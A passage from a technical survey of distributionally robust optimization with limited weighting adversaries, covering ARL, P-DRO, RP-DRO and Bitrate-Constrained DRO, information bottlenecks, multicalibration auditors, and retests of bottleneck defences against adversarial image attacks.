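If every input is unique and h can be any function, the best h equals 1 on exactly the training examples whose loss exceeds η, which gives joint DRO again. A sufficiently flexible adversary can recognise each example from its input, so hiding the label has no effect unless h is also too simple to memorise the data.

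With h restricted, the maximum may fall below the true worst case, so a low value no longer guarantees that every subpopulation does well. Duchi and colleagues address this by replacing the average excess over η with its p-th power mean, for some p above 1, which makes the objective at least as large as the marginal worst case. If the expected loss changes smoothly with the input, they can estimate this objective using functions h that give similar values to similar inputs. Their guarantee contains an error term that shrinks like $n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$ for n examples with d features. With p = 2 and ten features, halving this term takes about 2,000 times as much data. They report that the method does better than this in practice, and they suspect that the bound overstates the error.

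One can also give the adversary only some of the covariates. For instance, to prepare an image classifier for new countries, one can let x be the location alone and treat the rest of the example as part of y. The adversary then has to average over all images from the same location.

### All features and the label, with a small model

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, give the adversary every feature and the label, and limit it through the size of its model. They consider cases where privacy rules or the law keep race and sex out of the training data, but a developer still wants the model to work as well as possible for the group it serves worst. They hypothesize that the remaining features and the labels are correlated enough with the missing attributes for an adversary to find the groups that need help.

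The central idea is *computational identifiability*. Given a family F of functions that return yes or no for each example, a group is computationally identifiable if some function in F returns yes for exactly the members of that group. A family of simple functions can identify "applicants under 25 with no savings", but not a scattered set of mislabelled records.

Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL) replaces the yes-or-no function with a trained model f that gives each example a value between 0 and 1. The weights for n examples are

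$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_{j} f_j}.$$

The adversary and the learner take turns to update their parameters. Putting the weights into the average loss shows what the learner minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i \ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i \;+\; \frac{\sum_i f_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

This is the ordinary average loss plus the average loss in the region that f marks. Suppose f is 1 for 100 of 1,000 examples and 0 for the others. The marked examples get a weight of 11 and the rest a weight of 1, which puts 55% of the total weight on the marked region. No example drops out of training, and the adversary gains nothing by multiplying all its values by the same number. But the formula lets f mark a single example, which would then get a weight of 1,001, and only the limited flexibility of the adversary's model prevents this.

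Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their datasets, although the learner was a neural network with two hidden layers. They give no figures for larger adversaries, but the result makes sense for tables of 7,000 to 41,000 rows. A linear model has only about one parameter per feature, so it can fit broad patterns in the errors but has little capacity to pick out individual rows.

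They tested ARL on Adult (predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000), LSAC (predicting whether a law student will pass the bar exam), and COMPAS. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives the lowest AUC among the groups defined by race and sex, with unrestricted DRO tuned for overall AUC. The last two columns show how accurately a linear model could predict the hidden attributes from the features and labels.

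| Dataset | ERM | Unrestricted DRO | ARL | Race predicted | Sex predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

ARL improved the lowest AUC on Adult and LSAC and raised the overall AUC by about one point. On COMPAS the lowest AUC fell by 1.6 points, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as no notable difference. They attribute the failure partly to noisy labels and partly to race being hard to predict from the other columns.

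The accuracy figures only weakly support the second explanation. A model that always predicts the most common race has an accuracy equal to that race's share of the data, so an accuracy of 0.90 means little if nine in ten people belong to one race. Lahoti and colleagues also ran a version in which the adversary received race, sex and the label directly. On COMPAS this version reached only 0.681, less than a point above ERM. If giving the adversary the groups hardly helps, the difficulty of recovering them cannot be the main obstacle, and noisy labels look like the better explanation.

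The label seems to account for much of the gain on Adult. An adversary that saw only race and sex reached 0.875. Adding the label raised this to 0.882, about the same as the version that saw the label and the other features but neither race nor sex. Only 23% of people in Adult are in the higher income class, and ARL gave high weights to all of them, including those the learner already classified correctly. Fixed weights that correct for the frequency of each combination of race, sex and income reached 0.877. Part of ARL's gain therefore came from rebalancing the two income classes, which doesn't require finding any hidden group.

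A linear adversary also cannot express every group. A threshold on a linear score can pick out waterbirds on land, because that group scores highest when the label and the background each add to the score. In the earlier face classifier example, it cannot pick out young women and old men together, because it can only add a term for age to a term for sex. The designer can add a feature for the combination of age and sex, or use a larger model, though a larger model also regains some of the freedom to target individual errors.

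### Neural networks as adversaries

Text and images have no short list of columns for a linear model to use. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a generative model instead. Their method, P-DRO, trains a small language model $q_\psi$ that assigns a probability to each sentence together with its label. A copy $q_{\psi_0}$, fitted to the original training data, stays fixed. The weight of an example is

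$$w(x,y) = \frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}.$$

The two models start out identical, so every weight is 1 and the first training step is the same as in ERM. As training continues, the adversary learns to give more probability to the kinds of sentence the learner gets wrong. A sentence gains weight when it resembles difficult sentences, even if the learner gets that one right.

Training the adversary directly on the min-max objective was unstable, so P-DRO trains it as an ordinary language model on the training sentences, weighting each sentence in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where ℓ is the loss on that sentence and a lower temperature τ favours high losses more strongly. In a small test with two kinds of data, this change raised accuracy on the worse kind from 58.4% to 64.3% and reduced the spread between runs from 9.3 points to 1.3. On 25,000 tweets labelled as hateful, offensive or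 neither, P-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 53.2% for ERM and 54.1% for DRO with a KL ball, with almost no loss of average accuracy. Group DRO with known groups reached 74.5%.

P-DRO requires a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, and for images such models were too slow to use. In their later paper, Michel and colleagues dropped the generative model and trained a network to produce the weights directly. In this method, RP-DRO, the adversary can be any network that turns an example into a single score $f_i$.

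*Normalisation within the batch.* Neural networks train on small batches of examples, and computing scores for the whole dataset at each step would be too expensive. RP-DRO makes the weights sum to 1 within each batch:

$$r_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j\in\text{batch}} e^{f_j}}.$$

An example's weight now depends on which other examples are in its batch. If the adversary favours 5% of the data, 81% of batches of four contain none of the favoured examples, and the ordinary examples in those batches get more weight than they should under the adversary's weighting. With batches of 64, only 4% contain no favoured examples. Worst-group accuracy on the sentiment data rose from 37.5% with batches of 4 to 44.2% with batches of 64. ERM scored 33.0% in this experiment and 2.2% in the main one. The paper does not explain the difference, so the figures are useful only for comparing batch sizes.

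*A KL penalty.* The adversary maximises

$$\sum_i r_i\,\ell_i \;-\; \tau\sum_i r_i\log r_i,$$

where the second term penalises uneven weights. If the adversary could choose every $r_i$ freely, the best choice would be proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, which depends on the loss alone. A network large enough to produce those weights, and trained for long enough, would become an unrestricted adversary.

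*Simultaneous updates.* The learner and the adversary each take one step at a time, so the adversary never fully adapts to the current learner. This matters because RP-DRO's adversary is not small; on the sentiment data, it has the same architecture as the learner. Michel and colleagues suggest that simultaneous steps stop it from settling on individual difficult examples. In a toy problem, letting the adversary take extra steps between the learner's updates lowered worst-group accuracy, and more so for larger adversaries. But even a linear adversary failed to converge when it took 100 steps for each of the learner's, although the number of steps doesn't change the game's solution. Simultaneous updates therefore help at least partly by making training more stable.

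The following table gives worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over five runs. BiasedSST is the sentiment data with the added word, and FDCL18 is a larger set of hateful, abusive, normal and spam tweets.

| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 19.6 ± 7.0 | 68.3 ± 2.0 | 40.3 ± 2.3 |
| DRO with a KL ball | 28.1 ± 2.2 | 17.5 ± 6.4 | 72.2 ± 1.0 | 43.3 ± 3.6 |
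| P-DRO | 35.0 ± 9.4 | 30.3 ± 10.1 | – | – |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 ± 7.3 | 53.5 ± 1.7 | 73.5 ± 3.0 | 55.8 ± 9.2 |
| Group DRO, groups known | 67.7 ± 3.0 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 85.6 ± 1.0 | 89.2 ± 0.9 |

The KL ball was the best unrestricted method on all of these datasets. RP-DRO's advantage over it is large on the two text datasets and negligible on Waterbirds. On CelebA the gain of 12.5 points is probably real, but the spread is 9 points, so a single training run might easily not show it. The CelebA result is also still 33 points below Group DRO. Average accuracy fell relative to ERM, from 95.1% to 86.6% on BiasedSST and from 81.6% to 76.6% on FDCL18.

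The adversary's weights support the idea that it finds shared features. BiasedSST adds "so," to 95% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. (The later paper's main text has the correlation the other way round, but the minority reviews it lists fit this description.) Positive reviews with the added word make up about 2.5% of the training data. After one pass through the data, such reviews made up 26% of the tenth of validation reviews to which RP-DRO gave the most weight, but only 9% of the tenth with the highest loss. The adversary had found the pattern, although nearly three quarters of the reviews it weighted most heavily came from other groups.

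RP-DRO limits the adversary partly through how training proceeds, so it is hard to predict which groups the adversary will find. A linear adversary makes them much easier to predict. Another option is to penalise the information the adversary's model uses, as BR-DRO does, instead of shrinking the model.

### Auditors of limited complexity

Research on fairness uses a closely related idea to check and correct predictions. Lahoti and colleagues take the notion of computational identifiability from work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues on *multicalibration*. A model p that predicts probabilities is multicalibrated for a family of groups if, for every group S in the family and every predicted value v,

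$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - p(x) \mid x\in S,\; p(x)=v\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

with exceptions for very small groups. Among the members of a group to whom the model gives a 30% chance, about 30% should have the outcome. An *auditor* searches the family for a group that violates this condition, the predictions for that group are corrected, and the search starts again. Kearns and colleagues use a similar auditor for *subgroup fairness*, which compares rates such as false positives in each group with the overall rate.

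Like ARL's adversary, the auditor searches for a group that a simple function can describe, but it looks for a different fault. Suppose a model predicts 50% for a group whose outcomes are as random as a coin toss, and 10% for another group where the true rate is 20%. The cross-entropy loss is 0.69 in the first group and 0.54 in the second. An adversary that follows the loss chooses the first group, where no model could do better without more information. An auditor for multicalibration finds no fault there and chooses the second group, where the prediction can be improved. This avoids the problem that Konti and colleagues identified in ranking groups by their raw loss. But calibration can miss a failure that the loss reveals, because a model that gives every member of a group the group's average can be perfectly calibrated for that group and still be of little use to it.

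Lahoti and colleagues point to two other differences. The auditing methods assume that the protected attributes are available, and many of them try to reduce gaps between groups, which can make results worse for the group that was doing better. To test this, they compared ARL with a method that evens out false positive rates between known groups. That method narrowed the gaps, but on Adult its lowest group AUC was 0.835, below both ARL (0.881) and ERM (0.867). On LSAC it did slightly better than ARL, at 0.805 against 0.798.

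### What each choice leaves unprotected

Apart from inputs missing from the training data, which no weighting adversary can supply, the gaps depend on the design.

| Adversary's input and model | Shifts it cannot imitate |
|---|---|
| Predefined groups | Any change inside a group |
| Topics | Changes that cut across the topics |
| Difficulty bins | Changes among examples of similar difficulty |
| Covariates only | Changes in the labels for a given input |
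| All features and the label, linear model | Groups that only a combination of features describes |
| All features and the label, large network | Few in principle, but training may not find the group |

Using a covariates-only adversary means assuming that the same labelling rule applies everywhere, which often seems true. The assumption is reasonable when annotators label each example from the input alone, but less so when the label is a later outcome that depends on facts missing from the data. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. Income and location may affect the outcome and also differ between racial groups, so two people with the same recorded features can have different risks. Duchi and colleagues extend their method to cover a limited amount of such hidden variation, with a guarantee that gets weaker as the hidden factors matter more.

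Giving the adversary more features does not help a group that none of them reflects. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee nothing for a group that is not reflected in the features or labels, and that without demographic data it is also hard to tell whether the method has worked.

A small sample with group labels is enough for a quick check before training. The check is to train a model of the same type as the adversary, with the same inputs, to predict membership of a group that matters, and to compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common answer. If the model does no better, the adversary is unlikely to single out that group and needs either another input or a more flexible model. Adding an input is usually safer, since a larger model also makes it easier for the adversary to memorise individual examples.

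## Penalising the information the adversary uses

BR-DRO gives its weighting adversary each example's label and the learner's last-layer representation of the input, but penalises the adversary for the information it uses. The adversary can respond to any feature, provided that doing so raises the weighted loss by more than the penalty.

### Simple groups and the bitrate of a rule

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* assumes that the deployment data differ from the training data by a group shift, and that a simple rule identifies each group once the label is known. In Waterbirds, for example, the rule for waterbirds on land only has to distinguish land from water, because the label already distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds.

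The definition of "simple" starts from a prior π, a probability distribution over weighting rules that someone chooses without looking at the data. Each rule w gives every example a weight between 0 and 1. If δ is another distribution over the same rules, its KL divergence from the prior is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta\,\Vert\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\delta}\left[\log\frac{\delta(w)}{\pi(w)}\right].$$

A class of weightings is *bitrate-constrained* if it consists of the average weightings that some δ can produce within a budget γ:

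$$\mathcal{W}(\gamma) = \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\delta}[w] \;:\; \mathrm{KL}(\delta\,\Vert\,\pi) \le \gamma \,\big\}.$$

When δ puts all its probability on a single rule $w$, the divergence is $\log(1/\pi(w))$. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits needed to specify the rule to someone who knows the prior, which explains the word "bitrate".

Suppose ten yes-or-no attributes describe every example, giving 1,024 kinds of example, and a rule assigns each kind a weight of 0 or 1. There are $2^{1024}$ such rules. Let the prior put half its probability on the 20 rules that depend on one attribute, such as "outdoors" or "not outdoors", and spread the other half evenly over all the rules. Choosing a one-attribute rule takes 5.3 bits, while choosing an arbitrary rule takes 1,025 bits. An adversary limited to 6 bits can use any one-attribute rule at full strength, but it can mix an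 arbitrary rule into the prior with a probability of only about 0.6%, which hardly changes the weights.

The paper assumes that, for some prior and some small budget, the class contains the weights that turn the training distribution into the deployment distribution. The class must also contain, for each group, the function that equals 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere. Whether this holds depends on the prior. In the example, a group that combines two attributes, such as outdoors at night, needs 1,025 bits, the same as an arbitrary rule. If the designer reserves a quarter of the prior for the 180 rules that require two attributes, the group needs only about 9.5 bits.

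### Building the adversary

Keeping a probability distribution over all possible weighting rules is impractical, so the paper implements the limit with a *variational information bottleneck*. This is a network layer that passes on a noisy code instead of exact values, with a penalty on how much the code reveals. The adversary computes a weight in four steps:

1. It takes the features f(x) from the last layer of the learner's feature network, and the label y. Its own updates leave the feature network unchanged.
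2. An encoder turns the features into d means and d variances. Each label has its own encoder.
3. The adversary draws a code z of d numbers from the Gaussian distribution with those means and variances.
4. An output layer, again a separate one for each label, computes a weighted sum of the code and squashes it into a weight w between 0 and 1.

The paper uses the learner's features rather than the raw input because earlier research found that retraining only the final classifier can be enough to make a network robust to a shift. If so, the features already contain the distinctions a robust classifier needs.

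Each label has its own encoder and output layer, so the label can affect the weight without passing through the code. The adversary can therefore give all waterbirds more weight than all landbirds without incurring a penalty. The penalty applies only to distinctions between examples with the same label, which matches the assumption that groups are simple once the label is known.

The adversary's objective is to maximise

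$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)\,w\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x,y)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\big].$$

The first term rewards high weights on examples whose loss ℓ is above the threshold η and low weights on the rest. If the adversary could choose every weight freely, with no penalty on its code, it would set w to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The first term would then be the average of $\max(\ell-\eta, 0)$, as in CVaR DRO. The threshold also replaces the requirement that the weights average 1.

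The second term measures how far the distribution of each example's code diverges from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. If the encoder ignores the features and produces standard Gaussian noise for every example, the penalty is zero. The number β sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalised. If β is very large, the code contains no information about the features, and BR-DRO reduces to ordinary training with a fixed expected weight for each label.

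The learner and the adversary each take one step per round:

```
initialise the learner and the adversary
repeat for each batch of examples (x, y):
    compute the features f(x) and the loss ℓ
    compute the means μ and standard deviations σ
        with the encoder for label y
    draw standard Gaussian noise ε and set z = μ + σ·ε
    compute the weight w with the output layer for label y
    learner:    step that lowers  average(w · ℓ),  with w held fixed
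    adversary:  step that raises  average((ℓ − η) · w) − β · average(KL),
                with f(x) and ℓ held fixed
```

Writing the code as μ + σ·ε separates the random noise ε from the means μ and standard deviations σ, which the encoder controls, so training can adjust μ and σ with gradients. As in other robust training with neural networks, these steps may not reach the true solution of the game, and the paper acknowledges that there may be several local equilibria.

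### What a code costs

For one dimension of the code with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence from a standard Gaussian is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\right).$$

With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32. The natural logarithm gives the result in *nats*, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to 3.34 bits. The total for several dimensions is the sum of their individual values.

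| Mean | Standard deviation | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 3.34 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.81 | 5.49 |

Moving the mean away from 0 costs more the further it goes, and so does making the code more precise.

Suppose the code with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 raises an image's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The paper uses β = 0.1 on Waterbirds, so the penalty for this code is 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.23. If the image's loss is 2 above the threshold, the extra weight adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the first term, which is more than the penalty. If the loss is only 0.3 above the threshold, the extra weight adds 0.12, and the adversary does better without the code.

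### Why the average cost bounds the information

The *mutual information* I(Z; X) measures how much the code reveals about the input. It is the average of $\log\big(p(z\mid x)/p(z)\big)$, where p(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. This overall distribution is hard to compute, because it mixes the codes of every possible input. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, avoid the problem by substituting a fixed distribution r(z), such as the standard Gaussian. Multiplying and dividing by p(z) inside the logarithm shows the effect of the substitution:

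$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}\right] = I(Z;X) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\Vert\,r(z)\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information. The two are equal only if the codes of all inputs, mixed together, form a standard Gaussian.

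The penalty can be much larger than the amount of information the code carries about the image. Suppose half the images have a code with mean +2 and the other half a code with mean −2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is 3.34 bits for every image, but the code reveals only which half an image belongs to, which is at most 1 bit. The rest of the penalty, at least 2.34 bits, arises because a distribution with two narrow peaks is very different from a standard Gaussian. A low average penalty therefore guarantees that the code reveals little, but a code that reveals little can still have a high penalty.

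Alemi and colleagues assume that the code depends on the label only through the input. BR-DRO's encoders depend on the label directly, so the same derivation bounds the information the code carries about the input and label together, I(Z; X, Y).

### Three KL divergences

KL divergences appear in three places in work on weighting adversaries, and limiting one of them need not limit the others. They are easiest to keep apart by what they compare:

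- The *data KL* compares the reweighted data with the training data. KL balls limit it, and RP-DRO penalises it.
- The *rule KL* compares a distribution over weighting rules with a prior. It defines the bitrate in BR-DRO's theory.
- The *code KL* compares the code for one example with a standard Gaussian. It is the penalty in BR-DRO's training objective.

The ten attributes from earlier give 1,024 kinds of example, here all equally common. One adversary puts all its weight on the outdoor examples, which make up half of the total. Another puts all its weight on an arbitrary half of the kinds. Both use a code with mean +2 for the examples they select and −2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

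| Divergence | Outdoor examples | Arbitrary half |
|---|---|---|
| Data KL | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Rule KL | 5.3 bits | 1,025 bits |
| Code KL, average | 3.34 bits | 3.34 bits |

Only the rule KL distinguishes the shared feature from the arbitrary selection. The code KL depends on how much the code varies between examples, no matter how complicated the rule that produces it is.

The table shows that, for some encoders, raising β, the weight of the penalty on the code, does not lower γ, the limit on rules, although *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* describes it as a way to do so. If an encoder could choose each example's code freely, the training objective would split into a separate problem for each example. The best code would then depend only on that example's label and loss, so two examples with the same label and loss would get the same expected weight even if they had no features in common. RP-DRO's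 penalty has the same weakness when its network is large enough.

However, the code KL does favour some rules over others, because the encoder in BR-DRO is a single layer and has to use the same parameters for all examples with a given label. Suppose the mean of the code is a multiple of one feature, and two equally large groups are centred at +1 and −1 on that feature. To centre their codes at +2 and −2, the encoder must double the feature, which also doubles the spread within each group. If the code has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average KL is 2.3 nats when the feature's original spread within each group is 0.1, but 10.3 nats when it is 2. The KL is therefore lower for features that separate groups by a wide margin relative to the spread within them. The paper gives the background in Waterbirds as an example.

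In this restricted case, the code KL grows with the squares of the encoder's parameters. For a linear adversary with a Gaussian prior, the rule KL also becomes a penalty on squared parameters, so the theory and the practice are closer. However, the code KL penalises parameters more heavily when their features take large values in the training data, whereas the definition requires a prior chosen without the data. The code KL also does not penalise the output layer's parameters.

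The adversary's inputs raise a further difficulty because they make "examples with a high loss" a simple rule. In a two-class task, the learner's final classifier usually computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the last-layer features, and the loss depends only on this score and the label. The adversary receives both the features and the label, so one dimension of the code can carry the score, and the output layer can then approximate the weights of CVaR DRO. A landbird wrongly labelled as a waterbird is easy to pick out by this rule because its score disagrees with its label.

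This weakens the paper's argument that the adversary would have to memorise randomly mislabelled examples to give them more weight. Noise in the code can still make such selections less precise, but that protection comes from the penalty strength β, not from the simplicity of the rule. This is consistent with the paper's observation that BR-DRO performs much like CVaR DRO when the penalty is weak. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well the method resists label noise at a practical setting of β.

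### A bottleneck on the learner

The information bottleneck is older than BR-DRO, and researchers have mostly applied it to the learner. Tishby and colleagues proposed it in 1999 as a way to find a code that says as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about the input. The version by Alemi and colleagues trains a classifier to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,r(z)\big)\big],$$

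where q(y | z) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label after seeing only the code. The penalty is the same as in BR-DRO, but the code serves a different purpose. In Waterbirds, the adversary's code should keep the background, because the background shows where the learner fails. The learner's code should drop the background and keep the bird.

If the penalty is so strong that the code is empty, an adversary can no longer single out groups within a label, whereas a learner cannot classify at all. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues found that errors rose sharply once the code carried less than about 3.3 bits, the minimum for telling ten digits apart. With a well-chosen penalty, the code carried 10 to 100 bits and the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network.

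They also reported that the bottleneck made classifiers harder to fool. They explained that each image maps to a spread of codes instead of a single point, so a small, peculiar change to the pixels has difficulty passing through the bottleneck. They tested this on MNIST with an attack that searches for a small change in Euclidean distance. The ordinary networks misclassified every attacked image, while networks with a bottleneck were significantly more accurate over a fairly wide range of β.

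On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack altered 30 images so that the classifier would label each one a soccer ball. It always succeeded against the ordinary networks but failed on 13 images against the network with a bottleneck. The average change to the image also had to be much larger, at 43.3 compared with 6.5 for a similar network without the bottleneck. All 30 attacks still made the bottleneck network misclassify the image, though in 13 cases not as a soccer ball.

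In 2020, Fischer and Alemi went further, reporting that a related method, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), could beat adversarial training (training against a perturbing adversary) without losing accuracy on unaltered images. CEB replaces the fixed Gaussian r(z) with a separate Gaussian for each label, which gives a tighter bound and avoids penalising the code for information about the label itself.

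### Retesting the robustness claims

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) retested both methods with stronger attacks. Its co-authors included Alemi, who had worked on both earlier papers. They concluded that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence and that *gradient obfuscation* had probably inflated the earlier results. Most attacks follow the slope of the loss to find a harmful change. Under gradient obfuscation, the loss is nearly flat or very uneven around an image, so the slope gives little guidance and the attack may miss a harmful change nearby.

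The bottleneck models scored above 10% on MNIST under a simple attack that moves every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. This was one warning sign, because pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the allowed change was 0.5, which is enough to turn every image solid grey. No classifier can then do better than the 10% expected from guessing, so the attack had missed changes that were available to it.

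Korshunova and colleagues then limited the change to 0.2 and used *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that alters the image in many small steps while staying within that limit. A single run starts at a random point near the image and can get stuck. As they repeated the attack from more starting points, the bottleneck models' accuracy fell to zero.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, some ordinary networks with no defence scored higher against PGD from a single starting point than the 45.8% previously reported for an adversarially trained network. Under a stronger combination of attacks, the ordinary networks fell to zero, as expected. The CEB models varied widely between training runs with different random seeds, and the best reached 15.8%.

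The bottleneck may still have a real benefit. A few CEB models were clearly better than the undefended networks under the strongest attack, but Korshunova and colleagues could not explain why others with the same settings were not, and they call the comparison inconclusive. Even 15.8% is far below the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, so the results refute the claim that a bottleneck can replace adversarial training.

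A toy problem from the same paper suggests a reason. Each input has two features. The sign of the first always gives the correct label, and its value ranges from −10 to 10, so a small change rarely flips its sign. The sign of the second gives the correct label only 90% of the time, and its value stays between −1 and 1. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature, which is 1 bit. The trained bottleneck model also relied on the second feature, and changing that feature by 1 was enough to cause errors.

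The retest is not direct evidence against BR-DRO, because nobody attacks the inputs of a weighting adversary to change its weights. But the toy problem is relevant to any method that trains a bottleneck this way, because training may produce a code that uses other features as well, even when one feature is clearly the best choice under the exact objective.

### Combining bottlenecks with adversarial training

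Unlike adversarial training, a bottleneck does not directly penalise mistakes on altered images, so Korshunova and colleagues suggested combining the two. *IB-RAR* (2023) reports that adding a bottleneck term to existing adversarial training methods improves their robustness. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) gives results for several methods under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

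Some of these methods use *distillation*, in which a smaller network, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. RSLAD distils from a robust teacher without a bottleneck. HBaR, InfoAT and Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD) draw on the bottleneck idea in different ways. HBaR, for instance, replaces mutual information with another measure of dependence. TRADES is a common variant of adversarial training, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

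| Method | Bottleneck | Teacher | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: attacked | CIFAR-100: unaltered | CIFAR-100: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | no | 83.4 | 47.8 | 56.2 | 25.5 |
| TRADES | no | no | 83.5 | 49.8 | 57.4 | 24.9 |
| HBaR | yes | no | 85.1 | 49.8 | 59.1 | 25.3 |
| InfoAT | yes | no | 84.0 | 49.8 | 59.1 | 25.5 |
| RSLAD | no | yes | 83.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 28.4 |
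| IBD | yes | yes | 83.6 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 29.0 |

Without a teacher, the bottleneck methods are about as robust as the better of the two ordinary methods on each dataset. Their advantage is on unaltered images, where HBaR is about 1.6 points more accurate than TRADES on both datasets. With a teacher, IBD is less than one point more accurate than RSLAD under attack. This difference could be due to chance, since the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Having a teacher makes a larger difference, especially on CIFAR-100.

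IBD is also only loosely a bottleneck. It penalises the squared difference between the student's internal features and the teacher's, using learned weights to decide which layers to match, and has no random code or KL penalty against a fixed Gaussian. This transfers the teacher's features to the student but does not directly limit how much information about the input those features carry. In one training setup, the learned weights became equal, and removing the component that produced them raised accuracy under attack from 51.8% to 51.9%.

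Takahashi and colleagues extend IBD with a second teacher trained only on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, their best version raises accuracy on unaltered images from 83.6% to 84.0% and accuracy under attack from 51.8% to 51.9%, but takes about 1.5 times as long to train. On CIFAR-100, it gains 1.2 points on unaltered images and loses 0.3 under attack. These small changes come from adding a teacher, so they are not evidence about the effect of limiting information.

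*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) develops LaT-IB, a bottleneck method for training data with wrong labels, and also tests it on adversarially altered images. The paper argues that LaT-IB should inherit the robustness of earlier bottleneck methods because it limits information in the same way. After the retest by Korshunova and colleagues, similarity to those methods is a weak reason to expect robustness, and any test on adversarially altered images needs attacks with many starting points.

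### What a learner's bottleneck discards

A bottleneck on the learner also does not reliably remove spurious features. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, point out that it "blindly discards data-features" according to the strength of the penalty, without using knowledge of what will change. The classifier will keep working only if each code goes with the same labels at deployment as in training. Discarding information can make this more or less likely, depending on what is lost.

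In Waterbirds, for instance, a code that keeps only the bird predicts the label equally well on any background, while one that keeps only the background predicts it well in training but no better than chance once every combination of bird and background is equally common. Both codes could each fit into a single bit, so the penalty doesn't favour the bird. Only the prediction term does, because the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training images.

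Even this reason disappears when the training data contain no such exceptions. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* studies the most compact features that preserve all the information about the label, which an ideal bottleneck would find. If the training data cover every kind of input that can occur, and the labels for a given input stay the same, these features are also the right ones for an ideal dataset free of spurious correlations. If some kinds of input are missing, these features may not be the right ones. For example, when every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel in a desert, the background predicts the label as well as the animal does, and a code that keeps only the background is as compact as one that keeps only the animal. An adversary that reweights the training data cannot correct this either, because it cannot supply the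 missing images.

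## Penalising the size and number of the adversary's weights

BR-DRO also has a simpler version, in which the weighting adversary has no bottleneck and is a linear rule. For each label, it computes

$$w(x) = \sigma\big(a\cdot f(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where f(x) stands for the learner's last-layer features, a holds one coefficient per feature, and b raises or lowers the weight of the whole label. Coefficients like a are the adversary's own weights in the neural-network sense, as opposed to the weight w that it gives to an example. The adversary still seeks high weights for examples with a loss ℓ above the threshold η, but it now pays for its coefficients: either $\beta\sum_i a_i^2$, the *l2 penalty*, or $\beta\sum_i |a_i|$, the *l1 penalty*.

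### From a norm to a bitrate

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* justifies the l2 penalty with a particular prior. Let π make small coefficients more likely, and let the adversary's distribution over rules have the same shape, centred on a:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto e^{-|\theta|^2}, \qquad \delta_a(\theta) \propto e^{-|\theta - a|^2}.$$

Both are Gaussians with the same spread, so their normalising constants cancel, and

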